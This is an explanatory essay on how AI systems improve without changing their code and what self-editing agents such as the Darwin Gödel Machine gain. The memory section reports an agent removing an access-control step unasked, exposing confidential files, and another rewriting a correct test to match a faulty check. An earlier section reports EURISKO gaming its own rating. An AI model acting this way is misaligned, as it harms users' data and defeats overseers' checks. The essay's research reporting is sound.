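# Improving AI without access to its own source code, and the limits of human design speed

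## What is an AI system's source code, and what counts as improving it?

Self-improving AI is the idea that a machine good enough at designing machines could use that skill to improve itself or the machines that come after it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about it since at least the early 1960s. It has recently become a practical matter too, because AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build newer AI systems. People who worry about where this leads often suggest making it impossible for the AI to rewrite its own code, then switching it on. A participant in a 2010 forum debate proposed almost exactly that. People would first prove the program safe, and when they wanted something stronger, they would ask it to design a successor, which they would also check before starting it. Others in the debate doubted that the restriction would hold, or that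 it would make much difference if it did.

The suggestion assumes that an AI has its own code and that it would improve through changes to that code. Both assumptions fit the kind of AI that many people in that debate had in mind, but they fit modern language models rather poorly. These are programs that predict the next piece of a text, and companies turn them into chatbots and assistants.

### The layers of a language model

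Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published its dimensions, while the leading companies mostly keep theirs secret. Its training code defines the structure of a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and runs the procedure that sets those numbers. A bare working version of such code takes some hundreds of lines. Industrial versions are far longer because they have to coordinate thousands of chips for weeks and recover when some fail. The code contains no knowledge of subjects like chemistry or French grammar. The model learns these from its training data, about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and stores what it retains in its weights, the 405 billion numbers that training sets. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes.

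A separate, fairly small program runs the finished model. It loads the weights, then repeatedly applies them to the user's text to pick the next token. The scaffold is the rest of the software that makes a model useful for a task, including its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that keeps calling it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call this layer the harness, and point out that a model called once is not an agent but becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory. All of this runs on hardware.

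| Layer | What it holds | Rough size (Llama 3.1 405B where it applies) | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The network's shape and the training procedure | Hundreds of lines at the barest, far more in industrial use | The developer's engineers, increasingly with AI agents |
| Training data | Text and other examples | About 15 trillion tokens | The developer's data teams |
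| Weights | Most of what the model can do | 405 billion numbers, about 810 gigabytes | The training program; for a public model, anyone who trains a copy further |
| Code that runs the model | The steps from weights and input to output | Hundreds of lines at the barest | Engineers at the developer or the hosting company |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory, the calling loop | From a page of text to a large software product | Whoever builds the application, and sometimes the agent |
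| Hardware | Computing power | About 16,000 chips for training, a server or two to run one copy | Chip makers and data center operators |

An AI system's source code is the part that people can read as programs: the training code, the code that runs the model, and the software in the scaffold. The weights are not source code, because training produces them.

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next: L = −ln p. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The program uses calculus to find how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased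 slightly. It then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next batch of text. This method is called gradient descent. A large model goes through roughly a million of these steps, and later rounds of training, on example answers or on rewards for solving tasks, adjust the weights in the same way. Nobody picks the value of any weight, and researchers can so far explain only fragments of what the weights do together.

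### Seed AI, and why "its own code" has blurred

The idea of an AI improving its own source code made better sense for an earlier design. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) used the name "seed AI" for a system "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), pictured programmers building a mind from crude parts that already worked together, so that whatever intelligence it had could help rebuild those parts. At first the AI would improve only small pieces of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by the programmers. Later it might do better than they could, for instance because they could give it a sense for code comparable to human eyesight. Yudkowsky conceded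 that the weaker the AI is, the less of itself it can understand, so the scheme yields nothing until people have built an AI with some general intelligence.

The phrase "its own source code" has a definite meaning for an AI whose abilities lie in routines that somebody designed for a purpose. If such an AI wrote a better routine for storing and finding memories and swapped it in, its memory would improve. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a seed AI as one that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help.

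In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 defense of the institute's record, Soares and Bensinger recall that around 2003 deep learning (the training of large neural networks) did not work and nothing else worked very well. A reasonable guess was that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a seed AI, a small, clean program that would take over the job of improving itself. Deep learning instead produced capable systems that their makers do not understand. Soares and Bensinger maintain that the argument for self-improvement never depended on seed AI in particular. A commenter objected that the institute had actually meant to build one, which seems a fair correction to the history but doesn't affect the argument.

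If Llama rewrote its own training code, the model already running would not change. That code describes how to build and train a network of a certain shape, so an edit takes effect only after another training run, which requires thousands of chips and weeks or months of computing. Adjusting the weights changes what the model can do without any change to the code. The weights are somewhat like compiled code, the machine-readable form into which a computer translates a program before running it, but unlike a compiled program, they have no source text that explains what each part is for.

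Chatbots already normally operate under the lock that the 2010 proposal asked for. Most deployed models are frozen, meaning their weights no longer change, and a frozen model that only returns text to a user cannot edit its training code either. AI has still improved greatly, because people kept changing the other layers and training new models.

### Improvement, self-improvement and successors

Saying that a system has improved requires a measure of performance. A sorting program is easy to judge because it has improved if it produces the same result in less time or with less memory. A general-purpose system is harder to judge because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, as Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Chen and colleagues therefore define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing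 a better version of itself or of its outputs, where "better" means scored more highly by some evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater.

That definition is broad enough to cover a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake, though the gain disappears with the conversation. For the question of locked code, it is more useful to define self-improvement as a lasting gain in a system's abilities that the system itself helped bring about. Llama's original training does not qualify, because Meta's engineers did the work. Some programs that alter themselves do not qualify either. Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without becoming more capable.

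Recursive self-improvement also requires each gain to make the system better at producing the next one. Yampolskiy contrasts this with a programmer running an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, on the compiler's own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more the gains reach zero. The compiler has improved itself, but its optimization methods are the same as before. Yampolskiy also excludes a system that just buys more memory; it would have to invent a faster kind to count. In 2015 he called recursive self-improvement "a purely theoretical concept", with no working example in existence.

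An AI system can also help to design or train a new system, its successor, without changing itself. Yampolskiy saw little separation between this and self-improvement, because a program that improves itself recursively would end up replacing most of its code, making it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggested that such a program is really trying to create a different system that is better at reaching the same goals. Usage has since moved in that direction. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recursive self-improvement means an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help. A ban on an AI rewriting its own code, read literally, does not mention successors, and the 2010 proposal expressly invited the AI to design one.

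### Good's intelligence explosion

The older argument in this field was, from the start, about machines designing their successors. Its best-known form is a 1965 paragraph by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes this paragraph as its starting point. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under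 control. Many quotations drop this proviso, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* keeps it.

The argument doesn't require a program that edits itself. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the procedure more explicitly. People would educate a machine with the intelligence of a very gifted person, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good suggested letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger, because he worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. The 1962 version does assume that the machine can read its own design, even if it never alters it. The 1965 paragraph drops that assumption and requires only that the machine be skilled at designing machines.

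Good's paragraph does not establish that the gains would keep coming. Yudkowsky restates the issue using k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. Suppose each improvement in an AI makes possible k further improvements of equal size. The total from one initial improvement is then 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. At k = 0.5 the total never passes 2, and the improvements die out. At any value above 1 it grows without limit. Good treated the explosion as beyond question, but his argument gives no reason to think k is above 1. Those who expect a low k point out that in many computing problems each further step takes exponentially more work, and that easy discoveries run out. But Yudkowsky notes that evolution did not need exponentially longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had needed for the step before, and that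 an AI, unlike a human civilization, could use its gains to make its own mind bigger and faster.

### Human-only and human-led design

Claims about the slowness of human researchers often overlook the wide range of arrangements between people building AI unaided and AI building AI. In human-only design, people do all the research and engineering. They write the training code, choose the data and run the experiments, but gradient descent sets the weights. In human-led design, people choose the goals and judge the results, while AI does much of the work in between.

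By Anthropic's own account, its staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023. Then they began pasting in snippets from chatbots, then agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The research group Epoch AI has a scale for AI involvement that runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and none of it at AL5. The company made these ratings itself from internal records, and they place its work between the two ends of the scale, with humans still leading.

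Human-only design is limited by how fast people can think, write code and run experiments, while human-led design is limited by how fast they can decide what is worth doing and check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its engineers cannot read code as quickly as Claude produces it.

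## Can an AI get better without reading or changing its own code?

AI systems often improve without any change to their code. Game-playing programs have gone from random moves to superhuman play this way, and language models have raised their scores on mathematics tests by training on problems they wrote themselves. Someone or something still has to write the training program, supply material to learn from, provide a score and decide when to train again. The methods differ mainly in which of these jobs the AI does, and scoring is the job that matters most.

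### Self-play

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, is the classic case of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Its code stayed the same throughout. Whatever it learned went into the weights of a neural network that started out random. For any board position the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate v of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, the program uses the network to run 800 simulated continuations, favoring moves that look good and moves it has seldom tried. It then picks a move with a probability that matches how often the search visited it. At the end of the game the rules supply the true result z, and the training program adjusts the weights to make this quantity smaller:

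(z − v)² − π·ln p + c‖θ‖²

Here p stands for the network's move probabilities, π for the share of visits each move got in the search, and θ for the weights, which the last term keeps small. The first term trains the network to predict game results. The middle term trains it to bring p closer to π, which the search produces by looking ahead at later moves. Better move probabilities improve the next search, so later games provide better training data than earlier ones.

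Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training. It passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours, and the shogi version passed Elmo, the best shogi program, in less than two. In 100-game matches at a minute per move, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. But DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games, so the nine-hour chess run took about 45,000 chip-hours, or five years on a single chip.

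AlphaZero generated its own training games, but DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm, matched the network's structure to the board, programmed the rules and fixed the length of training at 700,000 steps. The rules determined the score of each game with almost no effort and without error. Few other activities can be scored so easily and reliably. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, made a similar point in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, an early 2026 report on efforts to let models keep learning after training: "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game." DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

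### Generate, check, keep, retrain

For language models, researchers replaced the game with a loop in which the model generates many answers, a program keeps the ones that pass a check, and the model trains on those. In STaR, an early version from 2022 that Chen and colleagues describe, people supply questions and answers, the model writes out its reasoning on each question, and the program keeps only the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Because the program checks only the final answer, it also keeps bad reasoning that gets there by luck. Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method, dropped the human-supplied answers. The same model writes and grades the responses, and is supposed to improve at both.

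*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses no outside questions. It starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

1. The Challenger practices asking. Suppose it writes: how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5? The Solver answers ten times and gives 15 six times, 21 three times and 14 once. The most common answer has a share p of 0.6, so the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½| = 0.8, less a penalty for resembling other problems in the batch. The reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree, which steers the Challenger toward problems at the edge of the Solver's ability.
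2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The program keeps a problem only if the most common answer came up between three and seven times. The digit problem survives, with 15 as its official answer. Ten identical answers would have marked it as too easy, and ten different ones as too hard or badly worded.
3. The Solver trains on the survivors. It tries each problem five more times, scoring 1 for a match with the official answer and 0 otherwise. If three attempts say 15, the average is 0.6. The training step then makes the three matching attempts more likely, since they beat the average by 0.4, and the other two less likely.
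4. The next round begins with the improved Solver.

The right answer is 15, but anyone who forgets that a three-digit number cannot start with zero gets 21. If six of the ten first answers had been 21, the round would have run the same way and trained the Solver toward 21.

Even so, the method worked for a while. Three rounds raised the average score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9 percent. Its average on general reasoning tests, which it had not practiced for, rose from 26.3 to 31.2 percent, but this gain almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the filter in step 2. They wrote the training program, chose the number of rounds, and wrote a prompt asking for competition problems too hard for most advanced high-school students, while the models supplied the questions, the answers and the score.

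It is less clear what the Solver gained. About a third of the improvement in mathematics appeared even when the Challenger was untrained, and the whole gain took only 45 training steps. Chen and colleagues describe a view that this kind of training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. That seems plausible for R-Zero, but it would not fit AlphaZero, which began with random weights and learned from games whose results were decided by exact rules.

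*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tests a method closer to studying, called SEAL. The model read a passage and wrote a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the text. A fixed program trained a copy of the model on the passage and the statements, and the copy then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The self-edits that helped most became examples for training the model to write better ones. People supplied the passages, the questions and the correct answers. The model could choose only its training data and settings and could not change the update procedure, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) makes explicit.

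A 7-billion-weight model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly with no training on the passage, and only 33.5 percent after training on the bare passage. Adding statements the model wrote before SEAL's training raised the score to 39.7 percent, and adding statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3 percent. After SEAL's training, the small model's own statements raised it to 47.0 percent. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-weight model chose its own training settings for abstract grid puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent (29 of 40 attempts). The researchers had picked the eight puzzles because the model could solve them with the best hand-chosen settings. When the model absorbed one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Each trial edit took 30 to 45 seconds because the program had to train and test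 a model to score it.

Other groups tried to check a model's answers more reliably without bringing people back in. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model invents small programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the solutions. According to *SPADE* (2026), a later self-play system, the only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged. Checking answers by running code did not always lead to higher scores. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, *Absolute Zero*'s method brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.4 in mathematics, below R-Zero's 49.9. On general reasoning, it did clearly better than R-Zero with one of the four models they tried.

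Much of the work in 2026 has extended these loops beyond mathematics and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information. One model writes questions whose answers a program can verify, and the agents match or beat strong ones trained on curated question-and-answer sets. *MM-Zero* (2026) does the same for reasoning about images and needs no image collection, because one copy of the model writes code that draws the pictures. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Agent0 adds tool use but still uses a majority vote to decide which answers are correct.

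In all these projects, people decided whether to train again, usually by fixing the number of rounds. A-Evolve-Training, a 2026 system in Chen and colleagues' survey, made that decision itself as well. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no human involved, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe of a 30-billion-weight model, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth among roughly 4,000. Partway through, the internal score kept reaching record highs while the outside score stayed the same, and the system began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. People had still set the goal and the range of changes it could try.

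### When the model marks its own work

R-Zero provides the best measurements of self-training going wrong. Huang and colleagues had another AI check the Solver's majority answers after each round, and also ran a version in which one model did both jobs.

| Round | Math score, two models (%) | Official answers correct (%) | Math score, one model (%) | Official answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
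| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

As the problems got harder, the vote became less accurate, and by the third round more than half of the answers the Solver was learning from were wrong. When a different AI judged the answers, more of them counted as correct, but the share still fell from 79 to 63 percent. The single model had worse answers from the start and declined after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because the model that sets the problem has the same blind spots as the model that solves it.

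Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. The 4-billion-weight Solver was still improving when only about half of its answer key was correct, while a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 71 percent of its key was correct. Larger models took longer to decline, but all eventually did. Huang and colleagues think that a model that trains only on its own output may also lose variety and exaggerate its own habits. Chen and colleagues connect this to a 2024 result in *Nature*, in which models that trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost the rarer parts of what they had learned and then degenerated.

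Chen and colleagues rank the ways to check an AI's work by reliability. Proof checkers come first, because they never accept a false proof. Next are tests that run a program, which are reliable but can miss faults. Below them are AI judges, which are limited by their own competence, and last is the model's own confidence. Across the 1,250 papers they surveyed, self-improvement was strongest where the checks were most reliable, though they say they observed this pattern and did not measure it. In one experiment they cite, which did measure the bottom of the ranking, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of new content per revision fell by 55 percent. A single outside check at the third round increased it again. In another of their cases, a model that grades itself builds up bias, because rewarding confidence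 reinforces the mistakes it is surest of.

Reliable grading doesn't guarantee stability either. In one 2026 study of training for programming, tests graded every answer, but the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero. By contrast, Chen and colleagues report a method in which a model starts with only unanswered questions, filters its own solutions by rechecking them, and still gets better at mathematics, science and programming. Loops with no outside signal tend to degrade, but in practice people can mix in real data or a few real checks. Nobody has worked out how little is enough. No way of grading essays, conversation or the choice of research problems is nearly as reliable as a test suite, and Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero would be hard to apply to such work.

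### Notes, memory and skills

A frozen model can still gain from experience if a record of that experience is stored outside the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts this as learning during use. The record can be a text file. The memory tools tested in *LOCA-bench* (2026) let a model create, read, update and delete files that remain available in later conversations.

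*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, organizes such notes into a playbook, an itemized list of advice in plain language. A language model fills three roles: a generator attempts a task, a reflector works out what helped and what went wrong, and a curator turns those lessons into small edits to the list. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds a teaching system on ACE, writes the step as P′ = Apply(P, Δ) and φ′ = φ. Each interaction changes the playbook P by the edits Δ and leaves the weights φ unchanged. The score may come from a reference answer or from what happened, such as whether a program ran. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists these advantages over retraining: people can read the notes, updates take effect at once, and new lessons do not overwrite old ones in the weights, a problem SEAL had. The notes are part of the scaffold, but an agent that edits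 them is not editing any program.

People wrote the underlying program in every one of these systems. The rest of the work was split in different ways.

| System | What changed | Where the material came from | What gave the score | Who decided on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Weights | Its own games | The rules of the game | DeepMind, in advance |
| STaR | Weights | The model's reasoning on people's questions | An answer key | The researchers |
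| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Weights | The model's responses | The same model | The researchers |
| SEAL | Weights | The model's statements about people's passages | People's questions and answers | The researchers |
| R-Zero | Weights | The model's problems and answers | A vote among its answers | The researchers |
| A-Evolve-Training | Weights | The system's choice of data | An internal measure and a public leaderboard | The system |
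| ACE | Notes | Records of its attempts | Reference answers or results | The program, after each task |

A skill is a more elaborate kind of note, usually a written procedure with code that the agent can run. Chen and colleagues report that on the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised agents' task completion rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by models made no measurable difference. Several 2026 projects try to make model-written skills as useful as human-written ones by testing and revising the drafts.

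Notes also tend to get worse as models keep rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports tests of seven published memory systems, including ACE, on simulated apps, shopping and science tasks. Each system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. Four stronger agents that could inspect, revise and delete their notes also declined, after at first doing better than they did with no memory. Of these, GLM 5.2 ended up where it had started, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below that. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the notes did not explain the decline.

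Much of the damage happens when an agent writes its notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), agents that relied on notes lost 58 points of accuracy, 47 of them because the model left out or garbled details while writing and only 4 because it later failed to find the right note. Storing the original text avoids nearly all of the writing loss, but searching that text then becomes the weak point. A better model doesn't always help. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that a model that is stronger overall can lose more facts when it takes over a memory that rewrites itself.

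An accurate note can also do harm if the agent applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a note from an earlier session in which it had deleted a scratch file. The agent later removed an access-control step without asking, which opened confidential case files to every reader on the account. It acted unsafely in all ten trials with the note. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a faulty fraud check whose test was correct. Without notes, it left the test alone in all 12 sessions, but each of six notes from harmless earlier work led it to rewrite the test to match the fault.

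*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) suggests linking every lesson to the record of the run that produced it. Rereading that record helps the agent recover missing details and reconsider bad advice, but it does not verify the lesson. The system learns only whether a run passed or failed, and its explanation of a failure may be wrong.

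## What does an AI gain when it can rewrite its own code?

The systems described so far got better while their programs stayed the same. Other researchers have built programs that can edit their own code. Measuring how much this access helps requires comparing such a program with a similar one that lacks it. The idea of self-editing programs is more than forty years old, but most of the good comparisons are recent.

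### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO around 1980. It used heuristics, rules of thumb such as looking at the extreme cases of an idea that has worked. EURISKO stored these rules in the same form as the ideas they operated on, so one heuristic could rewrite another, or itself. Its best-known success came in a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend an imaginary budget on fleets of spaceships and then battle each other. Lenat entered a fleet designed with EURISKO, mostly slow and heavily armored ships, in the 1981 national championship and won. He won again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules.

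The credit for these wins is in dispute. Lenat estimated in 1983 that about 60 percent belonged to him and 40 percent to the program. He had run EURISKO overnight and reviewed the results in the morning, throwing out bad ideas and steering it toward better ones. His estimate is a personal judgment, and it does not separate what the program gained by rewriting its heuristics from what it gained by trying many fleets. Outsiders had little chance to check, because Lenat did not publish the code. In 1984 two British researchers, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, questioned whether EURISKO's predecessor, AM, had worked the way Lenat's descriptions implied. Around the same time Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short mathematical program often produces another meaningful one.

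Self-editing also went wrong when one heuristic earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the credits for valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made. Lenat concluded that a self-editing program needs a small part that its rules cannot change.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but to guard against bad edits, it must first prove that the rewrite will serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems. For instance, a tool for running tests may help a programming agent in the setup it was tuned for but confuse the agent in another.

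### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with experiment. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, a scaffold around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose only tools run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The model's weights never change. The agent goes into an archive, and then a loop begins:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favor high scores and few offspring. Each agent's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solved 50 percent and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.125. One that solved 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, so the program picks the weaker agent about twice as often.
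2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

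The loop resembles a genetic algorithm, except that a language model writes each change for a reason instead of altering the code at random. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of its test sample, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

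The improvements were ones a human engineer might make. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Several comparison runs show where the gains came from. These scores are for the test samples, which is why the Polyglot score is higher than on the full benchmark.

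| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any edits | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, one poor edit spoiled everything that came after it, and the system hardly improved. In another run, the original agent did all the editing, so the agents in the archive improved but the editor did not. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore came from having the code edited at all, and the rest came from letting the improved agents do the editing. This split is rough, partly because the full run cost more than twice as much as the comparison run. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run three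 times on Polyglot and averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the result on that benchmark, at least, was not due to one lucky run.

The new scaffolds also helped other models, though unevenly. The best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved using o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

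### Editing with fewer tests, or none

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system in which the best agent so far makes each edit. Half of an agent's rating depends on its test scores and the rest on cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the system's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose unevenly from 17 to 53 percent. It reached 47 percent in round 9, fell to 27 in round 13 and jumped to 53 in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by seven points, so the exact peak means little.

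Much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which mattered because the researchers stopped each task after five minutes. The system gained little on hard mathematics and science questions. The agent could consult o3-mini, which scored 87 and 79 percent on these questions by itself, while the whole agent started out averaging 76. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well. They also had trouble getting the agent to propose good ideas. A poor early proposal tended to lead to similar ones in later rounds, and each one required a long edit and an expensive round of tests.

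Most of the money spent on such systems goes to testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350. Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tried leaving these tests out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). Their agent reads its own code, lists several weaknesses and writes a separate fix for each, starting from the same parent version. Simple checks discard versions that do not run. The agent then compares the remaining versions, decides which of their ideas fit together and combines those in a single new version.

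On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, this raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent in the same setting but took 8.8 times as long. So an agent can apparently make useful changes to its scaffold by reading the code, without a score on real tasks to guide it. This is surprising given the trouble with self-graded training, but a model that trains on wrong answers absorbs them, whereas editing the scaffold leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. A program that compiles and passes its basic checks has also passed an outside test. When Ren and colleagues removed those checks, performance collapsed.

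### Does the improved version become better at improving?

Higher scores alone do not show whether an AI has become better at improving its own code. Suppose an early agent improves its code by 2 points and a much later one improves it by 5. The later agent may be the better editor, or the code may have reached a state from which almost any editor could gain 5 points. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that observing a single line of development cannot separate these explanations if only one editor works on each state of the system. Researchers can separate them with a swap test, in which they give an early and a late editor the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results.

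The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is not quite a swap test, because the two runs soon produced different agents to edit. It does show that letting the editor change improved results over a whole run. The rising scores of Robeyns and colleagues' agent are even weaker evidence that changing the editor helps, because a fixed editor with 15 tries might also have made progress.

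The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing one's own code is a programming task, so practice at one helps with the other. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one editable program: a task agent that does the work, and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The system predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, and wrote the reward formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the typical run predicted 71 percent of the decisions correctly, up from zero, and the robotics score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original meta agent was kept unchanged, the typical results were zero and 0.213.

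The original task agent scored zero on the papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement was just learning to use the right one.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents could no longer change themselves and had 50 rounds to improve a task agent. Starting from the original task agent, the original meta agent achieved a gain of 0.0 and the evolved one 0.620. Moving the evolved task agent without its meta agent gave 0.100, and moving both gave 0.630. Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had developed methods that would help with most jobs, such as recording each version's score and keeping a memory of what earlier changes had done.

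In this swap test, the evolved editor clearly did better, but the editor it was compared with was very weak and usually failed to raise the task agent's score above zero. In a longer test, both kinds of system could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. The one that began with evolved agents finished at 0.640 and the one that began from scratch mostly caught up, finishing at 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. Their system also could not change how the loop tested its agents or, in the main experiments, how it chose parents.

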